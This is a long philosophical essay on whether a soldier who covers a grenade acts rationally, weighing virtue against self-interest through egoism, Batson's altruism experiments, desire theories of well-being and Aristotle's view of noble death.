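# Must Virtue Serve Self-Interest to Be Rational? The Soldier on the Grenade

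## What is the problem of the soldier on the grenade?

In one example from moral philosophy, a soldier covers a live grenade with his body and dies to save the men around him. The British philosopher J. O. Urmson introduced the example in his 1958 essay "Saints and Heroes". Philosophers have argued over it ever since, mostly about duty, but it also bears on the much older question of whether it always makes sense to act well. Nearly everyone admires the soldier. Yet many of the same people think a sensible person looks after himself, at least when he wrongs nobody by doing so, and by that standard the soldier did about the worst thing he could.

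In Urmson's story, which Dorsey (2013) quotes in full in *The Supererogatory, and How to Accommodate It*, a squad is practising with live grenades when one slips from a man's hand and rolls on the ground near the others. One of the squad throws himself on it. Urmson does not specify whether this is the man who dropped it. If he were, he might owe it to the others to put things right, so it is simplest to suppose that he is not.

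The soldier could have taken cover and lived. Ryding (1985), in *Moraliskt överkvalificerade handlingar*, reads the case that way and adds that nobody would have reproached him for it. The soldier knows this when he jumps. His act does save the others, and he gets no reward after death, neither heaven nor a medal that he could enjoy. The puzzle weakens if any of these details changes. A man who would have died anyway gives up only a few seconds of life, and a man who expects paradise expects to gain by dying. Real cases are messier. The US Marine Kyle Carpenter covered a grenade in Afghanistan in 2010 and survived but lost an eye, and a man with three seconds to act may not weigh anything up. The problem assumes that the soldier sees what he can do and what he will lose by doing it.

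### Four claims that cannot all be true

Each of these claims looks plausible on its own. ("The agent" is philosophers' term for the person who acts.)

1. The soldier's act is virtuous.
2. A virtuous act is never irrational.
3. An act is rational only if no alternative is better for the agent.
4. The soldier had an alternative that was better for him.

By claim 4, the soldier could have taken cover, and doing so would have been better for him than dying. By claim 3, an act with such an alternative is not rational, so covering the grenade was not rational. But the act was virtuous, by claim 1, and virtuous acts are never irrational, by claim 2, so covering the grenade was not irrational. These two results conflict if any deliberate act that is not rational is irrational. That assumption seems safe. A sneeze is neither rational nor irrational, but the soldier chooses knowingly, and by an irrational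 choice people just mean one that falls short of the standard for rational choice.

Any three of the claims are consistent, but together they entail that the remaining one is false. So someone who accepts claims 2, 3 and 4 has to conclude that the soldier did not act virtuously, however odd that sounds.

Claim 3 comes from a stronger theory, rational egoism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines as the view that a person ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises her self-interest. The conflict requires only the "only if" part. It does not depend on any view about motives, such as psychological egoism, the claim that everyone always aims ultimately at his own good. A soldier could act from pure love of his comrades and still fail the test in claim 3.

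### Virtue, well-being and sacrifice

A virtue is an excellent and settled trait of character, such as courage or justice, that shows in what a person notices, feels, chooses and does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) contrasts it with a habit like drinking tea, since part of having a virtue is accepting certain considerations as reasons. An honest person avoids telling a lie because it would be a lie, not for fear of exposure. One brave act therefore cannot establish that the soldier had the virtue of courage. Claim 1 requires only that he did what courage would lead a person to do, and for the kind of reason that moves a courageous person, namely that his comrades were about to die. This fits the account of courage that Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, attributes to Philippa Foot, a British philosopher who worked on whether it is rational to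 act well. On that account, courage is constancy in pursuit of a good aim when one knows the danger.

A person's well-being is how good their life is for them, and their self-interest is whatever serves it. Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists in. Some identify it with pleasure, some with getting what one wants, and some with things such as knowledge that are good for a person whether or not they want them. Others combine these views. The disagreement matters for claim 4 because, if virtue itself is part of what makes a life good for someone, the soldier who takes cover may lose something too.

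Self-sacrifice is a voluntary act that the agent knows to be worse for her than something else she could do. In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) counts an act as in the agent's best interest if the life she would lead by doing it is at least as good for her as the life she would lead under any alternative. Only an act that fails this test can be a sacrifice. Accidental losses do not count. Giving up a small pleasure now for a larger one later does not count either, because the agent is better off overall.

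Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, the article that shaped the modern discussion of the concept, concedes that a definition like this is too broad, because it includes trivial losses and people usually keep the word for very great ones. Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, suggests also requiring that the agent believe he is acting for someone else's benefit. The soldier's death seems to count as self-sacrifice under every version. But anyone who calls it that has accepted claim 4, and some heroes reject the word for what they did. Archer, in *Heroic Supererogation*, cites interviews with people who helped Jews escape the Nazis. Many said they could not have forgiven themselves for doing otherwise, and many reported a strong inner satisfaction. That is some evidence that they lost less than onlookers suppose. It is weaker evidence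 about the soldier, because he does not live to feel satisfied afterward.

Eudaimonia is the Greek word for a life that goes well as a whole. Translators usually choose "happiness" or "flourishing", but neither quite fits. "Flourishing" also applies to plants, and people tend to think that nobody can be wrong about his own happiness, though a person can easily be wrong about whether he has eudaimonia. Eudaimonism is the view that eudaimonia is the ultimate end that justifies how people live. Eudaimonists usually add that virtue is necessary for it or the best way to achieve it. Aristotle thought that virtue was necessary but that a good life also needs things that depend on luck, while Plato and the Stoics thought that virtue was enough.

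### Three senses of "rational"

According to the self-interest theory of rationality, also called rational egoism, the rational act is the one that is best for the agent over his whole life. By this standard, someone who puts off the dentist because next year's toothache does not trouble her today is acting irrationally.

On the coherence theory, being rational means having preferences, beliefs and intentions that fit together, whatever they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a person who intends to shop for groceries today, believes she must get on her bike now to do so, and does not intend to get on her bike. The combination is irrational, even though there may be nothing wrong with any of these attitudes on its own.

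Reason-responsiveness is the ability to recognise the considerations that count for and against an act and to be moved by them, whether they concern oneself or others. A man who bets his life savings on a horse may be perfectly coherent, if he loves risk enough. The bet is still irrational in this sense, because there is so much to be said against it, and some of what there is to be said may concern his children's dinners rather than his own. Fogal sums up this sense by equating being rational with being reasonable. Philosophers once took it for granted that rationality is about responding to reasons, then widely rejected the idea, and have lately been coming back to it, according to Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*

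Claim 3 expresses only the self-interest sense of rationality. If the soldier cares more about the squad than about his own life, and believes that only his body will stop the blast, then he would be coherent in covering the grenade but not in running. If rationality is responsiveness to reasons, his comrades' lives are at least the kind of thing that counts as a reason.

The contradiction disappears if "irrational" in claim 2 means "incoherent" and "rational" in claim 3 means "self-interested". But that leaves open whether the soldier's act was rational in the sense that matters for judging what he did. Anyone who says that coherence is that sense is no longer using claim 3 to answer the question, and must explain why self-interest is not the test.

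### Why expect a good act to be a rational one?

People outside philosophy would perhaps give up Claim 2 first and say that the soldier was magnificent but irrational. In *Rationality and Virtue*, Foot raises the difficulty by asking about acting justly against one's own interests. If such action is irrational, how can it be good, and if it is not good, how can a virtue require it? The virtues are supposed to be excellences, and a trait that regularly led people to act against reason would look like a defect, as recklessness does. A virtuous person also accepts certain considerations as reasons. If the soldier's courage led him to act against the balance of reasons, then it made him misjudge what his situation called for, and it is hard to see why anyone should want to be like that.

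Another argument comes from the meaning of "should". In *Rationality and Goodness*, Foot (2004) discusses a letter that a farm boy from the Sudetenland wrote to his parents in February 1944. He and a friend had refused to join the SS, and the authorities had condemned them both to death. Foot argues that the boy in effect told himself he should refuse because of the terrible things the SS did. But "should" and "shouldn't" are words about reasons for acting, so he would have meant that, all things considered, he had most reason to refuse. If he had no such reason, he was not entitled to use the word. The argument fits the soldier less well, since hardly anyone thinks he should have covered the grenade. Still, saying that he acted well seems to grant that he had good reason to do so, which is enough to make "irrational" sound wrong.

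The argument is not decisive, and Foot did not always accept its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) recounts that in 1972 she thought a man who sees no reason to obey morality's rules can be a villain without being inconsistent, much as someone can be rude without being irrational. She later changed her mind and argued that theories of rationality must be constrained by judgements about good action.

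### Why expect virtue to pay?

Claim 3 is troubling partly because people expect virtue to be good for the virtuous person. The classic statement of that expectation is in the second book of Plato's *Republic*. Socrates has just out-argued Thrasymachus, who held that injustice is more profitable than justice, but a young man named Glaucon is not satisfied. Glaucon divides good things into three kinds: those people want for their own sake, such as harmless pleasures; those they want both for their own sake and for their results, such as knowledge, sight and health; and those they put up with only for their results, such as exercise and medical treatment. Socrates puts justice in the second group, but Glaucon replies that most people put it in the third. They think the best thing is to do wrong and escape punishment, the worst is to suffer wrong with no power to retaliate, and justice is a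 compromise among people who cannot get the best.

Glaucon presses the point with the story of Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia. Gyges takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that he becomes invisible when he turns its setting inwards. He seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon argues that a just man and an unjust man would behave alike if each had such a ring. If somebody had the ring and never touched what belonged to others, people would praise him to one another's faces but privately think him a wretched idiot.

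The ring story is a test of why people act justly. It cannot settle whether justice is good for them, since people are often tempted by things that harm them. So Glaucon compares two whole lives. One man is thoroughly unjust and has a perfect reputation, with the offices, marriages and money that go with it. The other is thoroughly just, but until he dies everyone believes he is the worst of men. His fellow citizens whip him, rack him, burn out his eyes and finally impale him. Glaucon asks which man is happier. His brother Adeimantus adds that parents and poets praise justice only for its rewards. He asks Socrates to leave reputation aside and show what justice by itself does to the person who has it.

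Socrates accepts the challenge to show that justice benefits the just man. He has already put justice among the things that anyone who wants to be happy will want both for their own sake and for their results. He could have answered, as many modern philosophers would, that justice concerns what people owe each other and that whether it benefits the just man is beside the point. Socrates and his challengers both assume that a sensible person needs to see what virtue does for him before he can be expected to honour it, and the later demand that virtue benefit the virtuous person comes from that shared assumption.

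Glaucon's tortured man is the closest ancient parallel to the soldier, but the soldier is in one way the harder case. The tortured man keeps whatever good justice does to his soul until the end, and Socrates can appeal to that benefit. The soldier dies too soon for his courage to do him any good. Nor can we defend his act in the usual way, by saying that decent behaviour brings a long-term gain, as when keeping an inconvenient promise earns trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes of this case that there is no long-term gain when the immediate loss is one's life.

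The soldier also differs from the just man in that he could choose safety without wronging anybody. Urmson used this to argue that some acts are supererogatory, meaning good to do but beyond what duty requires. The example is also a clean test of the link between virtue and self-interest, because a soldier who takes cover faces neither punishment nor deserved blame.

If claim 1 is false, the soldier made a mistake and did not act virtuously, however much people admire him. If claim 2 is false, an act can be both virtuous and irrational. If claim 3 is false, a person can be fully rational in knowingly choosing what is worse for himself. If claim 4 is false, the soldier was, on balance, no worse off for giving up his life.

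## If he did what he most wanted, did he sacrifice anything?

The soldier covered the grenade voluntarily, and of the things he could do in those seconds, it was what he most wanted to do. It is therefore not obvious that he lost anything. If he didn't, claim 4 is false, because he had no alternative that was better for him. Some people reach this conclusion through a theory of motives, on which everyone always aims at his own good. Others reach it through a theory of well-being, on which a person's good consists in getting what he wants. The two theories are easy to confuse, but they need different answers.

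### Could he have lived with himself?

Psychological egoism is a theory of motives. Egoists allow that people want to help one another, but deny that anyone wants this for its own sake. On their view, people want to help in the way they want to see the dentist, for what it gets them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* illustrates this with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who was supposedly defending the view when he broke off to save some piglets from drowning. His companion thought Lincoln had just refuted himself. Lincoln replied that he had done it for his own peace of mind, which he would not have had all day if he had left the old sow worrying.

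An egoist can treat the soldier in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the suggestion that he could not have lived with himself if he had let the others die, and so was sparing himself years of guilt. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article on the psychology of helping, adds three other explanations, which are hope of praise, hope of a reward in an afterlife, and misjudgement. The details of the puzzle rule these out, so guilt is the only one left.

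Even if he acted to escape guilt, claim 4 could still be true, because egoism concerns what he aimed at, and people who aim at their own good often fail to achieve it. If he overestimated how bad the guilt would be, taking cover would have been better for him. To refute claim 4, an egoist has to add that the soldier judged correctly and that guilt really would have destroyed nearly everything good in the decades ahead. That may be true of some survivors, but it is hard to believe of all of them, especially since a soldier who takes cover wrongs nobody.

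The guilt also needs explaining, because a man who cared nothing for his comrades and felt no duty towards them would not feel guilty. Joseph Butler, an English bishop, made the general point in a sermon of 1726: nobody would enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone unless he already had an appetite for food. We feel pleasure at getting something, or pain at losing it, because we already wanted it. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, and David Sloan Wilson, a biologist, call this argument "Butler's stone" and think that it proves less than Butler supposed. An egoist can agree that the soldier already cared about his comrades but say that he had come to care because caring was in his own interest.

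The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose 1965 essay on psychological egoism is a standard source, traced much of the view's appeal to a play on the word "satisfied." As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his point, a desire is satisfied when the thing wanted comes about, while a person is satisfied when he feels pleased. Everyone who acts is trying to satisfy his desires in the first sense, but it does not follow that everyone is after the pleased feeling. The grenade is a clear case of the difference, because the soldier's desire is satisfied if the others survive, but he is not there to feel anything about it.

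Sober and Wilson also stress that egoism is a sweeping claim. It covers every ultimate desire that anyone has, so it is false if even one person wants someone else's good for its own sake. Evolution does not favour egoism either. Biologists call behaviour altruistic when it lowers an organism's own fitness, roughly the number of its descendants, and raises another's, whatever the organism wants or whether it wants anything. Parents who care about their children for the children's own sake may leave plenty of descendants, so natural selection could easily have produced them.

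These replies show that "he couldn't have lived with himself" is one hypothesis among others about what moved the soldier. They don't show which hypothesis is true, but psychologists have tried to test this one.

### Batson's experiments

The American social psychologist C. Daniel Batson began from the little-disputed finding that people who feel empathy for someone in need are more likely to help. An egoist can explain this by saying that watching someone suffer is unpleasant and that helping ends the unpleasantness. Batson's idea was to let people end it by leaving instead. Someone who only wants relief should be as happy to leave as to help, but leaving would not satisfy someone who wants the victim to suffer less.

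Batson and four colleagues reported the test in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). Forty-four college women watched what they thought was a live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. The video was a recording, and Elaine was acting. After two trials she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to mild shocks, and the assistant suggested that the observer might like to take her place. Some of the women had learned that they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused, while the others had learned that they could leave. The experimenters varied empathy by showing each woman a questionnaire about Elaine's values and interests, with answers made to be either very similar to the woman's own or very different.

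Among the women who thought Elaine unlike them, 64 per cent agreed to take the shocks when refusing meant watching more, but only 18 per cent did when they could leave. Among those who thought her like them, the figures were 82 and 91 per cent, so an easy exit made no such difference to the more sympathetic women. The sample was small, with forty-four people in four groups, but Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments that made escape easy in other ways and involved another kind of need.

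In one experiment on empathy and helping, when the experimenters described the shocks as clearly painful though not harmful, even women who felt a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out that this fits altruism, since a real desire to help can lose to a strong desire to avoid pain. But it limits what the experiments can tell us about the soldier. They are evidence that people can want another person's good for its own sake when helping means taking some mild shocks. The soldier accepts death, and in the laboratory that motive would have given way in most people long before the stakes were that high.

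Batson's group tested other selfish explanations. In a 1986 study by Jim Fultz, Batson and others, students read notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet and then had a chance to befriend her. Some believed that nobody would know if they declined. Those who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time than those who had read the notes objectively, whether or not anyone would find out.

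But the egoist's explanation of the grenade case depends on distress that would last after an escape, and a person can walk out of a room and still be troubled by what is happening in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that hardly anyone who left his mother in grave distress would expect to stop thinking about her. If the sympathetic women expected to go on thinking about Elaine, helping was their only way to get relief, and Batson's results fit egoism after all. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could put the victim out of their minds. Those who felt empathy still helped when they expected to forget without much trouble. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to testing the claim that the soldier "could not have lived with himself", and its result counts against the egoist.

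According to the encyclopedia, Batson's findings are impressive but "not conclusive". The basic link between empathy and helping looks solid, and William McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed it in a preregistered 2018 study with 680 online participants. But people who believe in an all-seeing God might help for fear of punishment even when no human is watching, and nobody has properly tested that. People might also help out of habit, or to follow a moral principle or some other social rule.

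These gaps matter less for claim 4 than for Batson. He wanted to show that altruism exists, so he has to exclude every other explanation. Only explanations in terms of the soldier's own good threaten claim 4. A soldier who covers the grenade out of habit, or because he thinks a rule requires it, is no more an egoist than one who does it out of love. The divine-punishment hypothesis is egoistic, but it does not fit a man who expects nothing after death.

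### Overvold's argument

Suppose the soldier wanted his comrades to live for their own sakes. Someone can still say that he got what he wanted, and that being well off means getting what one wants. This is the desire theory of well-being, which has attracted many philosophers and economists because it lets each person's own concerns determine what is good for them. The economist Amartya Sen identified the problem with it in 1977, calling it "definitional egoism". If a person's interest is by definition whatever he chooses, he counts as pursuing his own interest however he lives.

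In 1980 Overvold turned the worry into an argument against a careful version of the desire theory that Brandt had once held. On this version, a person's interest is whatever he would most want if he had all the relevant information vividly in mind. The information condition excludes desires that rest on mistakes, since someone who wants to drink from a glass without knowing it contains poison would not benefit from drinking.

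Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, restates Overvold's definition of self-sacrifice as three conditions: an expected loss of well-being, a voluntary act, and an alternative that the agent correctly predicts would serve him better. With these conditions, the argument runs:

1. An act is in a person's interest if and only if it is the one that he would most want to do, given full information.
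2. A person who acts voluntarily does what he most wants to do.
3. A person who sacrifices himself acts voluntarily and knows what he is giving up.
4. So a person who sacrifices himself does what he most wants to do, with the relevant information before him.
5. So his act is in his interest, and no alternative would be better for him.
6. But self-sacrifice requires an alternative that would be better for him.
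7. So nobody can sacrifice himself.

The conclusion is stronger than psychological egoism, which holds that people never in fact put others first at their own expense. If Overvold's premises were true, doing so would be logically impossible, like being a married bachelor.

Overvold thought this absurd and rejected step 1. He imagined a father who isn't rich but wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and the sons go on to happy lives. Heathwood adds that if the father had decided to live, he would have had spells of guilt about the college fees, got over them, and led a long and satisfying life. It seems plain that he gave up something good. But according to the theory in step 1, he gave up nothing, because he preferred the outcome he chose.

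The soldier is in the father's position. If step 1 is true, his knowing choice to jump shows that jumping was best for him, so claim 4 is false. The novelist Ayn Rand accepted something like this when she defined sacrifice as giving up a greater value for a lesser one. By that definition, a man who dies for what he values most makes no sacrifice.

A soldier might object to step 2 by saying that he did not want to do it at all but had to. Overvold anticipates this and uses "want" to cover any motive, including a sense of duty. That protects step 2 but makes step 1 much harder to believe. If a man can "want" to do something he dreads merely because he ends up doing it, it is unclear why getting what he wants should be good for him.

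In later work, as Mariqueo-Russell reports, Heathwood distinguishes two senses of desire. In the thin sense, a desire is any state that moves a person to act. In the richer sense, which he calls genuine attraction, it involves enthusiasm or excitement or finding the thing appealing, and only this kind counts towards well-being. On this view, a soldier who covers the grenade from a grim sense of duty gains nothing by it. But Mariqueo-Russell replies that a parent about to die for her children might feel something like enthusiasm when she thinks of what would happen to them otherwise, and she would still be sacrificing herself. Likewise, whether the soldier jumped gladly or grimly may reveal something about his character, but it should not decide whether he lost his life for nothing in return.

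Another reply is that the soldier acted from a moral belief and not from any desire. Some philosophers think beliefs can move people by themselves, and if so, he need not have done what he most wanted. Heathwood thinks it unwise to rest a theory of well-being on an unsettled dispute about motivation. This reply also doesn't cover a soldier who acted simply out of love for his friends.

### Which of his desires count?

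Overvold himself proposed that a desire bears on a person's interest only if the thing desired could not possibly obtain at a given time unless that person existed at that time. The desire to eat a good meal counts, since nobody can eat a meal without existing. The soldier's desire that his comrades live does not count, since they can live whether or not he does. That desire still moves him, but if it is excluded, what he wants most is presumably to stay alive, so taking cover would have been better for him and claim 4 is true.

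Suppose the soldier's motive were slightly different, and he wanted above all to do his duty, or to be the one who saves his comrades. Neither can happen without him, so both desires pass the test, and by that test covering the grenade was in his interest. But he dies in the same way as the first soldier and loses the same years. It is hard to see how he could have lost nothing merely because his strongest desire included himself.

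In his reply to Overvold, Brandt pointed out that if a person's main concern is that he himself act morally, Overvold's theory leaves open the possibility that acting morally never goes against his interest. Brandt called that ingenious but a little counterintuitive. He had by then given up the desire theory, partly because people's desires change and partly because an event hardly seems worth having if the person does not like it when it comes. He held instead that how good an event is for a person depends on the gratification it would bring him if he were well informed. A dead man has no gratifications, so on Brandt's view the soldier's loss is about as large as a loss can be.

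The limit also leaves out too much. Heathwood objects that if someone's greatest desire tonight is for his team to win, and it does, then things have gone well for him in that respect, even though the team could have won without him. The same goes for his children's success.

In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett (2025) makes a more promising proposal, that something is good for a person to the extent that he wants it for his own sake. A desire has an owner, an object and a strength, and Barrett argues that we often also have it for someone's sake. A father who wants his daughter to win a prize may want this for her sake or for his own, and the two desires can be equally strong and have exactly the same object.

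This handles both soldiers better than Overvold's test. The one who wants his comrades to live presumably wants it for their sakes, so their survival does not compensate him for his death. The one who wants to do his duty normally wants that for the sake of others too, or for nobody's in particular. In either case claim 4 is true. However, Barrett thinks that people in close relationships come to want each other's good partly for themselves, as when a mother tells her son to wear a helmet "for me". Men who have served together may feel like that about one another. If so, the soldier does gain something when they survive, but it would make up for losing the rest of his life only if he cared about them in a peculiarly self-regarding way.

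Barrett distinguishes wanting something for a person's sake from wanting it as a benefit to him. If "for my own sake" just meant "because it would be good for me", he would be using the idea of a person's good to explain itself. His example is a parent who tells a grown child: you are doing very well for yourself, but you live like a villain, and for your sake I want you to be good, even if it makes you worse off. This seems to make sense, which suggests that the two kinds of wanting are different. Barrett does not define the notion further and takes it as a basic fact about desires. Readers who want a definition will be dissatisfied, though the difference between the two fathers is real enough.

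Connie Rosati, an American philosopher of well-being, questions Overvold's idea of sacrifice rather than changing which desires are relevant. She argues that whether a theory of well-being makes self-sacrifice impossible depends on what self-sacrifice is, and on her analysis it need not be opposed to self-interest. Some cases seem to support her. Suppose a woman gives up a career she loves to look after her brother and finds, years later, that she is happier than she would have been. We can say that she sacrificed her career without claiming that she is worse off overall. An account of this kind might count what a person gives up without subtracting what he gets back.

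If Rosati is right, a desire theorist can call the soldier's death a sacrifice and still deny claim 4, because claim 4 concerns the overall balance. So her reply weakens Overvold's argument but does not support the claim about the soldier. That claim has to rest on the judgement that he would have had many more years, and that they would probably have been worth having.

### Forty lost years

Heathwood thinks a desire theorist can accept that judgement without excluding any desires. In his view, the mistake was to judge lives by which one the agent prefers at the moment of choice, an approach he calls Life Preferentism. His own candidate, Desire Satisfactionism, takes each possible life and adds up how well it satisfies the desires the person has in the course of it. The agent's present preference is one desire among thousands, and the desires he would have had at fifty count just as much.

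To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the soldier has a desire of strength 100 that the others survive and a desire of strength 60 to go on living. Satisfying a desire adds its strength to the balance, and frustrating it subtracts the same amount. If he takes cover, he lives forty more years, and in an ordinary year his satisfactions exceed his frustrations by 10, even allowing for grief and some guilt.

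| | Covers the grenade | Takes cover |
|---|---|---|
| Desire that the others survive | +100 | −100 |
| Desire to go on living | −60 | +60 |
| Forty further years | 0 | +400 |
| Balance | +40 | +360 |

He prefers to cover the grenade, because 100 is more than 60. On Life Preferentism, that makes covering it best for him. On Desire Satisfactionism, taking cover is better for him by 320, so he knowingly chooses what is worse for him. The forty years count as zero in the left-hand column because the desires that would have filled them never exist, and so are neither satisfied nor frustrated.

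If no one who really grasped these figures would choose 40 over 360, Overvold's problem comes back, because the soldier would always prefer the life with the higher balance. But people do fail to act on desires they know they will have, as when they put off a dental appointment out of weakness. Heathwood also gives a case that doesn't involve weakness. An evil genius offers a good Samaritan a life of decadence, which she will enjoy while everyone else is miserable, or a life of toil, which she will hate while everyone else flourishes. She chooses the second, even though she understands that the first would satisfy her desires far better.

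Heathwood also has a reason, independent of sacrifice, for preferring his theory, because people's attitudes to their own lives change. A survivor might wish at twenty-five that he had died with his friends and be very glad at sixty that he had not. If his preference settled how good his whole life was, the same life would be good or bad overall depending on when he was asked. Heathwood's theory avoids this because it sums over the whole life, and that total is the same whenever he is asked.

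The theory permits sacrifice but does not guarantee it. Suppose guilt and grief would have spoiled the survivor's life so badly that each year brought him a net 2 instead of 10. His lifetime balance would then be 40 whether he died or survived, and if the years were any worse, he would do better to die. So the egoist's story about guilt may be true of some soldiers, but it is now a claim about how their lives would have gone, so it needs evidence about those lives.

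The other limit is more awkward. If we keep the good years the same and strengthen his desire to save the others, the balances are equal again at 260, and beyond that covering the grenade is better for him. A soldier who cares enough about his friends therefore loses nothing by dying for them, and the more devoted he is, the less he gives up. That seems backwards to me, though some people will find it plausible. A theorist who agrees with me has reason to adopt something like Barrett's restriction as well, which would exclude that desire from the sum however strong it was.

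Another reason to doubt the +100 is that, according to some philosophers, a person benefits from a satisfied desire only if he still has the desire when it is satisfied. Barrett leans toward this view. The others are safe only once the grenade has gone off, and by then the soldier is dead and has no desires, so on this view their survival does him no good.

Heathwood's theory has less to count as a sacrifice when an act takes only a little of the agent's time and none of her later years. He imagines Alice, who would love to go dancing with her friends on Friday but spends the evening at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. He argues that the disco would have given her new desires, for the next song or for her dancing partner, and that these count toward her welfare in the life where she goes. If we insist that she would have spent the whole evening wishing she were at the soup kitchen,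 it is no longer obvious that she sacrificed anything.

Mariqueo-Russell instead denies step 2. Desires do not always move people in proportion to their strength, so a person can act on a weaker desire for someone else's good and frustrate a stronger one of her own. This probably happens, but it creates a problem as a defence of claim 4, because a soldier who acts against his strongest desire looks irrational even by the coherence theory, which would otherwise count him as rational. We can defend claim 4 without saying this about him, because his loss is so large.

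So claim 4 holds, at least for a soldier who had decent years ahead of him. We can infer what he cared about from the fact that he did what he most wanted, but not whether he was better off. Anyone who thinks he lost nothing has to argue that the act was better for him than forty more years of life, as Aristotle did when he said that the man who dies nobly takes the greater good for himself.

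## Can dying bravely be good for the person who dies?

Aristotle discusses brave deaths in two places in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, and the two passages are hard to reconcile. In Book 3, on courage, he says that a brave man facing death is pained because he knows he is losing the greatest goods. In Book 9, where he asks whether people should love themselves, he says that those who die for others choose a great prize for themselves. If the prize is worth more than what they lose, the soldier had no better alternative and claim 4 is false. His act would be good for him because acting virtuously is the main part of eudaimonia, not because he got what he wanted.

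### What the brave man loses

Aristotle generally expects virtuous people to enjoy acting virtuously. Roochnik (2015), in *Courage and Shame*, quotes his remark that nobody would call a man just if he did not enjoy acting justly. Courage is hard to fit into this view because it gets people wounded and killed. Aristotle first compares the brave man to a boxer, who takes painful blows for the sake of a crown and the honours of victory. The boxer's goal is pleasant, but the pain surrounding it hides this. The comparison does not fit a brave man who dies, because the boxer survives to enjoy his crown.

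He then says that death and wounds will be painful to the brave man and against his will, but that he faces them because it is noble to do so or shameful not to. The more virtuous and the happier he is, the more the prospect of death will pain him, since life is most worth living for a man like that. The best professional soldiers may therefore be less brave men who have no other goods and will sell their lives for small profits. On this account, a better man loses more by dying, whereas adding up satisfied desires implied that the soldier lost less the more he cared about his friends.

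This does not quite amount to claim 4, because a person can lose something great and still have had no better option, like a woman who agrees to an amputation to save her life. In his discussion of courage, Aristotle does not weigh what the brave man loses against what he gains.

### The great prize

Aristotle takes up this question in his discussion of self-love. "Lover of self" was an insult in Greek, much as "selfish" is in English, and Aristotle thinks people are right to reproach those who grab money, honours and bodily pleasures. But they call this self-love only because they too suppose that these are the best things to have. Nobody would use the insult for a man who was always eager to act more justly and temperately than anyone else. Yet that man takes the best things for himself and gratifies his understanding, which Aristotle regards as what a person most truly is.

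Aristotle's good man takes for himself *to kalon*, which translators render as "the noble" or "the fine". He will give away money if his friends will have more as a result, because they get the money and he gets the fine, which is the greater good. He will give up honours and offices for the same reason and, if necessary, his life. Aristotle says he prefers a short period of intense pleasure to a long one of mild enjoyment, a year of noble life to many haphazard years, and one great action to many trivial ones. He adds that those who die for others presumably get this. The Greek word behind "presumably" is weak, and other translators have "doubtless" or "perhaps", so Aristotle may be less confident than some English versions suggest.

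These comparisons also make the choice look easier than it is. By Aristotle's own account of courage, a good man who dies at twenty gives up the kind of life most worth living, not haphazard years and trivial actions. The hard choice is between one great action and forty good years with many fine actions in them, and Aristotle's preferences do not cover it.

### Does he come out ahead?

Salmieri (2014), in *Aristotle on Selfishness?*, takes the talk of a prize at face value. He thinks Aristotle deliberately praised "selfish" people to attack the assumption behind the insult, and he compares the insult to criticism of a man on a fad diet. One critic says the man is obsessed with his health, which concedes that the diet is healthy. Another says the diet does him no good. People who call a thief selfish are like the first critic, because they concede that the loot is good for the thief. Aristotle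 denies that it is. On Salmieri's reading, Aristotle never describes virtue as requiring a sacrifice, meaning a net loss.

Richard Kraut, a scholar of ancient philosophy, looked for cases where virtue requires people to act against their own good. One is an official whose good consists in political activity but who must step down when his term ends, because justice requires people to take turns. Salmieri replies that the official's good is governing well, not holding power, and that once his term is over he can govern well only by leaving. This is so even if he would have been better off in circumstances where he could justly have stayed.

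The reply suggests how to fit Aristotle's two discussions together. The brave man is right to be pained, because he would have been better off if the danger had never come. Now that it has come, he has no better option than to face it. His loss, like the loss of the leg in the amputation, is real but worth it. But he is losing "the greatest goods", so it is hard to see what greater good he could be getting.

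Someone who dies for his friends in order to win a prize does not seem to be dying for his friends. Julia Annas, another scholar of ancient ethics, suggests that self-love justifies the act but does not move the man who does it, who thinks only that virtue requires this sacrifice. Salmieri objects that on Aristotle's view the man is not making a sacrifice, and a wise man's virtue does not depend on a false belief. He points out that a decent person buys a present for a friend's sake, but would not steal to do it. The thought that the present is a proper one is part of his motive, yet his affection is still real. In the same way, the soldier could jump both for his comrades' sake and because it is fine to do so. This is a good answer to the charge of selfishness, but it does not help to show that the soldier is better off.

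The answer depends on what "the fine" is. Kim (2021), in *When Aristotelian Virtuous Agents Acquire the Fine for Themselves*, argues that it is virtuous activity. As evidence, he cites Aristotle's discussion, in the chapter before the one on self-love, of why benefactors love the people they help more than those people love them. Aristotle's explanation is that craftsmen love what they make, and poets love their poems as if they were their children, because a maker's own being is at work in the thing he makes. A benefactor is likewise most fully himself in helping, while the person he helps gets only something useful. On this reading, when the good man takes the fine for himself, he is exercising his own virtue. Kim adds that the outward act alone is not enough. A man who fell on the grenade by accident, or covered it for money, would do what the soldier does without exercising any virtue.

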